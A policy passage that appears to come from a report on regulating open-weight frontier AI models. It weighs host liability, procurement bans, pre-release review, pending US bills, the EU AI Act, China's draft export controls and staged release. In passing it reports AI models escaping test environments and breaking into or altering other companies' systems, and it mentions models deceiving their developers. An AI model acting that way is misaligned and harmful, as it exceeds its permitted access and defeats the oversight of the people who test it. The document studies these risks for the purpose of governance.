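Sanctions discourage hosts from dealing with a developer, but a law could also regulate the hosts directly. Lawfare's account of the dispute mentions a push to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models, though this is only a proposal for now. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes ineffective export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

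Host liability still works after a model is published, because most users of the largest open models rent access from hosts. A law could make hosts pay for damage if they failed to take reasonable precautions, which would give them a reason to monitor use. It could instead make them liable simply for offering certain models, but that would mainly give them a reason to drop those models.

Neither version would cover someone who runs a private copy, and customers could move to hosts in other countries. The operator of a website that only distributes weights also knows much less about how people use them than a company that runs the model. If the law treated both alike, download sites would probably remove the files, which would raise the free-speech question again.

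### Bans on government use

A government has more freedom in deciding what to buy for itself. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. The House committees' recommendation to keep Chinese models out of federal systems is not binding.

Procurement bans work as well after a model is published as before, because an agency controls its own computers. They also apply to a model from a decentralised network, since the agency needs to know what it is running but doesn't need to find the developer. Identifying a base model inside another company's product is harder, as Composer 2 showed.

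Even the power to exclude a supplier from government work has legal limits. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein considers the attempt legally dubious, and in June Anthropic was still fighting its exclusion from Pentagon work in court. An agency can choose another supplier for security reasons, but a court may object if the agency uses the label to punish a company. A procurement ban also leaves private firms free to use the model.

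### Review before release

Only a review before publication can keep a dangerous open model from spreading, but no US law generally requires one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between developers and officials. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out that the order rejected a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing new models.

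In practice, cooperation soon became hard to refuse. The order against Anthropic followed ten days later. OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. According to Steptoe, the list wasn't public and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become permanent.

In August, the administration reportedly exempted American open models from review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes such exemptions, but also opposes a ban on open models. The timing of review matters most for these releases because officials can stop them only before the weights are published.

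The government has continued to add requirements for frontier developers in general. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given these developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The paper describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

### What the bills in Congress would change

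Three proposals would give this kind of review a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Revised bill | Independent organisations verify developers' work, with no binding federal safety standards |
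| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test models inside companies, and models must meet federal standards |

Hashim and colleagues describe no special treatment of open weights in any of the three, so the effects on open weights must be inferred from the general provisions. MONITOR applies to them most directly because it requires approval before release, so an American company would have to wait for permission to publish. Moonshot could still publish in China, and Americans could download the result unless another rule stopped them.

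SAFE AI would involve the government even earlier, since evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' abilities. These powers would work equally well whether or not the developer later published the weights. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would add civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

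The emergency authority would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. That delay is especially long for open weights, because leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking in July and would probably pass today's best closed models well before the reviews began. An emergency order issued after publication could stop American hosts but not private copies.

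SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. With a hosted model, a court can identify the company that trained and ran it. With an open model, someone else may have fine-tuned the weights, removed the safeguards and connected the model to dangerous tools before the harm occurred. Courts would have to decide how much of that harm the original developer caused, and their decisions would largely determine how costly it is to publish a model.

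Definitions in these proposals can fit open models badly. The July version of FRONTIER required developers to report critical safety incidents, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Unauthorised access is an important warning sign for a closed model, but it means little when anyone may download the weights. Reporting other incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer, still makes sense during the developer's own testing.

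Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would cover only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Limits like this protect small companies but could fail to cover a decentralised network. The computing for Covenant-72B cost roughly $1.6 million, and the people who supplied it weren't one company with shared revenue. A non-profit could also fall below the limit however capable its model was. Basing the rule on a model's abilities would avoid this gap, although somebody would still have to submit the model for testing.

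### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act is already binding law, and it treats open models more leniently in some respects. Article 53 normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers don't have to do this if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

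The exemption doesn't apply to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their developers have the same duties whether they publish the weights or keep them.

Many models that people call open fail the licence condition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit use based on the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. For this reason, Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify even if it were below the computing threshold.

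Covenant-72B shows how the rules might apply to a decentralised model. The guidelines generally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³. That is large enough for the basic duties to apply, but far below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the model's licence qualifies, the documentation duties do not apply. Regulators could treat the organisers as the model's provider, but they would be unsure whom to ask for a copyright policy if a network had no organisers.

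Fine-tuning exposes a bigger gap. Under the guidelines, someone who changes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about seven times the computation used in the Covenant-72B run. Removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that amount, so the person most likely to make an open model dangerous will usually have no duties as a developer under the Act, though criminal law still applies. The original developer has to consider such changes before release. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing frameworks weren't ready for models that are easy to modify and permanently released.

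### China's draft export controls

China may introduce its own controls on the models that other countries download. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

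China's draft controls the transfer of the technology itself but not its remote use. This is closer to the traditional idea of an export, and it lets Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign customers. The American order of June did almost the opposite, since the US Commerce Department treated remote use as an export while its regulations exempted published weights.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 should therefore stay available. The exemption doesn't cover a future model before its release, so if that model is on the final list, Moonshot or Z.ai would apparently need a simplified licence to publish it. The effect depends on whether officials routinely approve such requests.

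The EU's exemption reduces paperwork for developers that have chosen to publish, but China's draft would give officials a say in whether developers publish. That could give the Chinese government, as well as Chinese companies, power over foreign users who depend on the next release. The rules aren't final, but until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

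### The tools compared

The last column of the table assumes a network with no organiser that a government could identify. Today's networks have organisers, so the legal tools that act on developers would work better against these networks than the table suggests.

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Before or after publication | A network with no central developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on a hosted model | The provider and its foreign users | Only while the provider has the sole copies | No, because nobody could carry it out |
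| Export licence for closed weights (abandoned in May 2025) | American holders of private weights | Before | Partly: American participants who send private weights abroad |
| Sanctions listing (threatened) | Americans who deal with the listed company | Both, but weak against free private copies | Hardly, because there is no owner to list |
| Liability for hosts (proposed) | Companies that host or distribute the model | After | Yes for companies that offer the model, no for its training |
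| Procurement ban (in force in some places) | Government agencies and sometimes their contractors | Both | Yes, but only for government use |
| US review before release (voluntary, with open models reportedly exempt) | American frontier developers | Before | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (not law) | Developers, and companies inside the country that offer a blocked model | Mostly before | No for training, partly for hosts |
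| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers that offer models in the EU | Both, but officials can't recall copies | Hardly, because no one takes on the developer's duties |
| China's draft controls (not final) | Chinese companies that send technology abroad | Before | Partly: participants in China |
| Chip and remote-access rules (in force) | Chip exporters and data centres | Both | Partly: participants who need controlled chips |

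## Whether governments should constrain open frontier development

A government that can restrict open models could leave their publication alone, support it with public money, test models and hold back the dangerous ones, or forbid publication of the most capable weights. Advocates of these positions agree on more than they appear to in public. Much of their disagreement is about what should happen when a model fails a safety test.

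### Free release

In July 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an industry reply dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights lower costs, give customers control of their data and increase competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models.

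The letter admits that once a model's weights are public, modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss.

Many of the signatories would profit from openness. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that can run anyone's models. Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI host models, and DoorDash has used Chinese ones. Google and OpenAI have less obvious reasons to sign, because they depend on closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that they joined late, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, since it has never published a model's weights. Because there are commercial interests on both sides, the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

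Kristian Stout, writing in Truth on the Market, argues that a ban would mainly protect a few American companies from competition. He would rather providers watched their hosted models for misuse, because they can see suspicious payments, accounts and patterns of questions. He also thinks that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and other attacks on billions of devices.

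AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. In August 2025, it found little evidence that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk. GLM-5.3's hacking ability has since weakened that claim, at least for cyberattacks.

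The weakest part of the case for free release is its assumption that defenders will gain at least as much as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos of the research group SaferAI, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The imbalance could be much worse in biology. Stout's remedy also does nothing about private copies, which no provider can monitor.

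### Concentrated control

Supporters of openness also fear that a few companies will control technology that everyone needs. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism". Small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work but could only rent the tools, and the owners could raise prices or change the terms.

The industry letter also argues that relying on a few closed models is a security risk, because each one is a single point of failure. Closed developers can lose control of their own systems. Stout describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

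The same worry applies to governments. When the United States ordered Anthropic in June to restrict its models, foreign customers lost access within hours. A memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests that if open models stay competitive, who leads at the frontier may matter less to many countries.

Open weights only partly spread power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that people who download a model can use it but don't become frontier developers. They still lack the computing power to train its successor. Open weights protect users from high prices and sudden cut-offs, but a few companies still decide what to build next and whether to publish it.

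Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most about a different kind of concentration, in which an authoritarian government trains the most powerful model in secret and gives it only to its army and security services. Publishing other models wouldn't prevent that. He would try to prevent it by restricting chip sales and large-scale distillation.

### Release with public support

Some supporters of openness want governments to actively support open development. The industry letter asks governments to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

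The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes supporting European open-weight developers through public purchasing instead of direct subsidies. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, so directing 1% of that to these developers would give them €20 billion in annual sales. The think tank would combine this with release standards and better defences against misuse, because a single serious incident could discredit open models altogether.

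These proposals assume that users will choose domestic models if good ones exist. That is plausible, since companies such as DoorDash chose Chinese models for their price and performance. But public funding doesn't make a dangerous model safer to publish, and it could make a government less willing to stop a release, because officials would be blocking a product they had paid for.

### Testing, with delay for dangerous models

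Three days after the industry letter, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. But he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks and for signs that it might act against its developers' intentions. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

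Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University made a similar case in Tech Policy Press in August. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that publishing them should not exempt the model from the same tests. He would ban models that failed, and enforce the ban through download sites and cloud companies. Some criminals would still get copies, but ordinary businesses would find the models much harder to use.

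MacCarthy makes a persuasive case for testing open and closed models alike. His answer to the objection that people can strip out an open model's safeguards is less persuasive. He replies that they can do this to closed models too, but Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that only the provider of a hosted model can detect such an attempt and cut off the customer. They cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

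An open model should therefore face a harder test, in which evaluators first remove its safeguards. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines reports doing this with its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they were no more dangerous than open models already available. Such a test can't cover every later modification, so a determined attacker might achieve more than it shows.

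The main argument for delay is that a government can allow publication later but can't undo it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also stresses. Delay is worthwhile if:

chance of serious harm × chance that tests catch it × size of the harm > monthly benefit of release × months of delay

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $40 billion of harm, and three months of testing before release would prevent the harm in half of those cases. Testing would then prevent an expected $1 billion of harm. If the public loses $200 million for each month without the model, the delay costs $600 million and is worth it. But if other companies' models would cause three-quarters of the harm anyway, testing prevents only $250 million of it, which is less than the delay costs.

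The calculation leaves out another harm that may be hard to reverse. If a long delay lets a few companies become dominant, publishing later may not restore competition.

The effect of a testing rule also depends on the testers' powers and speed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The developer of a hosted model could still act on late results, but results for an open model would be useful only before release.

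Critics also suspect that tests would amount to a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Astral Codex Ten notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so approving only harmless models could soon exclude the best ones. That would depend on the pass mark. A rule that fails any model with hacking skills would exclude most of the capable models, while a rule based on the harm a release adds would allow many of them.

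### A ban on the most capable weights

Few people openly argue for a ban. An early paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that developers should keep some future models closed, "at least not initially" releasing them as open source. Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, go further. They would sort AI systems into three tiers:

- Systems for learning, with limited abilities, should be as open as possible.
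- Systems for research and business could have open weights or require users to register, depending on their abilities.
- Frontier systems should be available only to vetted organisations, through services that record their use, and never as public downloads.

They argue that tests apply to one version of a model, while the public can turn it into thousands of others that nobody has tested. They think that above some level of ability, the loss of control is too dangerous, however well the first version did in tests.

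*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to significantly help amateurs carry out attacks would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. That average could represent a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million. The estimate is one person's judgement, and the same essay argues that open models also help researchers reduce the even larger risk of AI taking control from people.

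It is hard to decide which models a ban should cover. A ban on all models near the frontier will sometimes cover harmless ones, and it will stop covering a dangerous one as soon as better models appear. A ban based on specific abilities avoids both problems, but it needs the same tests as the previous proposal. In practice, this ban and that proposal differ mainly in whether a developer can ever earn permission to publish.

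An Astral Codex Ten post argues for waiting until a serious incident before restricting anything. It predicts that hacking will cause billions of dollars of damage before it threatens society, and that voters will then demand action. AI would also probably make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so there should be a warning. The post acknowledges that such attacks are rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that the warning could come too late. Waiting has another drawback, even for hacking. By the time of the first incident, the model responsible and others like it would already be on many people's computers, and a new ban would cover only their successors.

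### Restrictions by one country or several

The usual objection to a national ban is that users will turn to foreign models. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that stopping American open releases probably wouldn't slow China but would lead other countries to build on Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models already have more than 200,000 derivatives. *The Open Weight Paradox* warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative may reduce governments' visibility more than they reduce the danger.

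A ban on open release delays the spread of a dangerous ability until a developer outside the ban releases a model that has it. Suppose companies in countries A, B and C plan to release equally capable models in January, May and the following January.

| Countries that ban publication | First release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | May | 4 months |
| B | January | None |
| A and B | January of the following year | 12 months |

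The United States is currently closer to country B, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. An American ban alone would therefore hardly delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but would still make American companies lose users.

An agreement to limit the publication of frontier models would not need many members, because only a few companies, mostly in China and the United States, publish models near the frontier. It would also be easier to check than a limit on training, since a company can train a model in secret but others soon notice when it publishes one. A thief or disloyal employee could still leak the weights anonymously.

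It is unclear whether China would agree. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both governments had signalled plans to restrict open models. But a week earlier, President Xi Jinping had called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and presented China as a provider of AI for the world, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. China would lose some of the influence that comes with this role if it held back its best models.

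Amodei and MacCarthy both think limited cooperation with China is possible, because AI-assisted biological attacks would threaten China too. MacCarthy suggests that the United States make access to its market depend on passing safety tests, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take part. An agreement on a few dangerous abilities seems more realistic than one on all frontier models, and would preserve most of the benefits of openness.

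### How staged release would work

Özcan and colleagues, in their report for the Centre for Future Generations, propose deciding how open a model should be from evidence about its safety. Combined with the order of access that Thinking Machines suggests, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Evaluators test the model against specific threats before anyone outside the company can download it.
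2. If it passes, the company publishes the weights.
3. If it exceeds a danger threshold, vetted defenders get access first through the company's servers, so that they can find and repair weaknesses.
4. Approved researchers then study the model in a sandbox, where they can experiment without holding the weights, or download it under security rules like those for medical databases.
5. The public gets monitored access, and evaluators look for misuse.
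6. The company publishes the weights only if the evidence now supports it. Özcan and colleagues insist that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all".

The fourth step has a serious weakness, because one leaked copy is enough to make the model public. If 200 laboratories each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

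With ten laboratories, it would be about 10%. Sandboxes are therefore much safer than downloads for the most dangerous models, though they limit what researchers can do.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that nobody has settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. It also has an interest in the scheme, because one of the stages it recommends is letting customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, and it runs a service that does this.

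The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for AI companies that cooperate against security threats and distillation. To qualify, companies would have to agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Leading American companies want legal protection for this cooperation. As Lawfare explains, competition law can treat some agreements between rivals, such as a joint pause in development, as illegal restraints of trade.

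| | Staged release | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer above the danger threshold, if a law requires it | Companies that want protection from competition law |
| The default | Weights stay private until the evidence supports release | Companies publish on schedule if a model passes |
| Main benefit | Time for defenders to prepare | A steady supply of American open models |
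| Main weakness | No agreed evidence for moving between stages | Companies can refuse the trade |

### A model with strong hacking skills

Suppose an American company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and write working exploits for them. The best open model is six months behind. Makers of ordinary software need two months to find and repair the flaws, and makers of hospital equipment need ten.

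Under staged release, evaluators remove the model's safeguards and find that it can do far more than any open model, so the company keeps the weights private. In the first month, the company gives access to software makers, hospital suppliers and other defenders. After three months, it opens a monitored service to the public.

After six months, a foreign company publishes an equally capable model. If the evaluators consider only the harm that another release would add, they may now approve publication, even though hospital equipment will be vulnerable for another four months. The least careful publisher in the world then determines when everyone else can release. If the evaluators follow the stricter rule of Özcan and colleagues, the weights stay private until the release would be safe. Hospitals would gain little extra protection, because attackers could already use the foreign model, and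 the American company would lose users to it.

If the new model also fails its evaluation under the safe harbour, the company could keep its promise by publishing an older model that passes, provided the agreement counts that model as capable enough. Users would get an American alternative to Chinese models, and rival companies could share information about attacks without fear of a competition lawsuit. But a company that earns money from its closed models would have an incentive to publish the weakest version the agreement allowed. A fixed schedule might also pressure evaluators to pass something.

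Both schemes would keep the most dangerous model private at first. Staged release does more to prepare defenders, while the safe harbour gives users more certainty about future open models. A government could combine them by requiring companies to test their models and give defenders early access, and by offering legal protection to companies that regularly published models that passed.

### A decentralised run with no developer

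Neither scheme works well if many independent owners train the same model and nobody is in charge. A staged release needs someone to submit the model for tests and control access to it. Participants usually hold the weights already, so the network can't give vetted defenders access first. The safe harbour doesn't help participants who don't need protection from competition law and may intend to publish the model anyway.

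Voluntary testing may also be patchy. Özcan and colleagues observe that community projects typically have no formal process for deciding on releases and do not systematically study possible threats.

A government's testing institute could still track how the model's abilities were growing before training ended, by joining an open run or downloading intermediate versions. Covenant-72B took about six months from the start of work to the finished model, which would be long enough for testers to warn defenders. If the model proved dangerous, officials could forbid domestic companies from hosting it and act against participants in their own country, but they couldn't make foreign participants delete their copies.

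If the network split the model so that nobody held all of it, publishing it would at least take another step. But testers would then need the network's cooperation to run the whole model.

For now, the networks have organisers, and their models are far behind the frontier. A government could use this time to require organisers to test intermediate versions of their models and agree on conditions for stopping a training run. Participants could write those conditions into the training software, but they could also change the software later.

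### Whether job loss justifies restriction

A ban on publishing weights would tend to raise the price of new AI abilities, because fewer companies could sell them. The effect on jobs depends on whether people are cheaper than closed models. In the earlier example, an hour's work costs $12 with an open model, just enough to cover the computing, and $20 with a closed one. The table compares a ban with an $8 tax on each hour of AI work, whichever model a firm uses.

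| Policy | Job that costs the employer $18 an hour | Job that costs the employer $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Open models allowed, no tax | The firm automates and saves $6 | The firm automates and saves $13 |
| Ban on open models | The person keeps the job | The firm automates and saves $5; the provider earns $8 above its computing cost |
| Open models allowed, $8 tax | The person keeps the job | The firm automates and saves $5; the government collects $8 |

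The ban and the tax protect the same job, and both raise the price of AI by $8. The ban gives that $8 to the closed provider, while the tax gives it to the government, which can use it to help the person who lost the $25 job. The $8 would replace less than a third of the lost wage, so the government would need broader taxes to provide adequate income support.

The comparison assumes that officials can collect the tax even when firms run private copies. Taxes on consumption or profits avoid that problem but wouldn't protect the $18 job.

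A real ban would also protect fewer jobs than the example suggests. It would cover only future releases, so firms could keep using Kimi K3 and other models that are already public. Closed providers would keep improving their models. If open models usually match closed ones within months, keeping the next few open models private would give workers little extra time compared with the years that retraining or changing careers can take.

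Businesses and consumers would pay more if governments restricted open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar argument about costs to Congress in December. The group represents software companies, which have an interest in cheap models. Higher prices would also hurt workers who use AI in their jobs and firms that compete with foreign companies still using open models.

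Job loss is a weak reason to restrict the publication of frontier models. If a government wants to slow automation, a tax or rule on all AI use would cover closed models too and would not give their providers extra profit. Income support would help people who would lose their jobs even if publication were banned.
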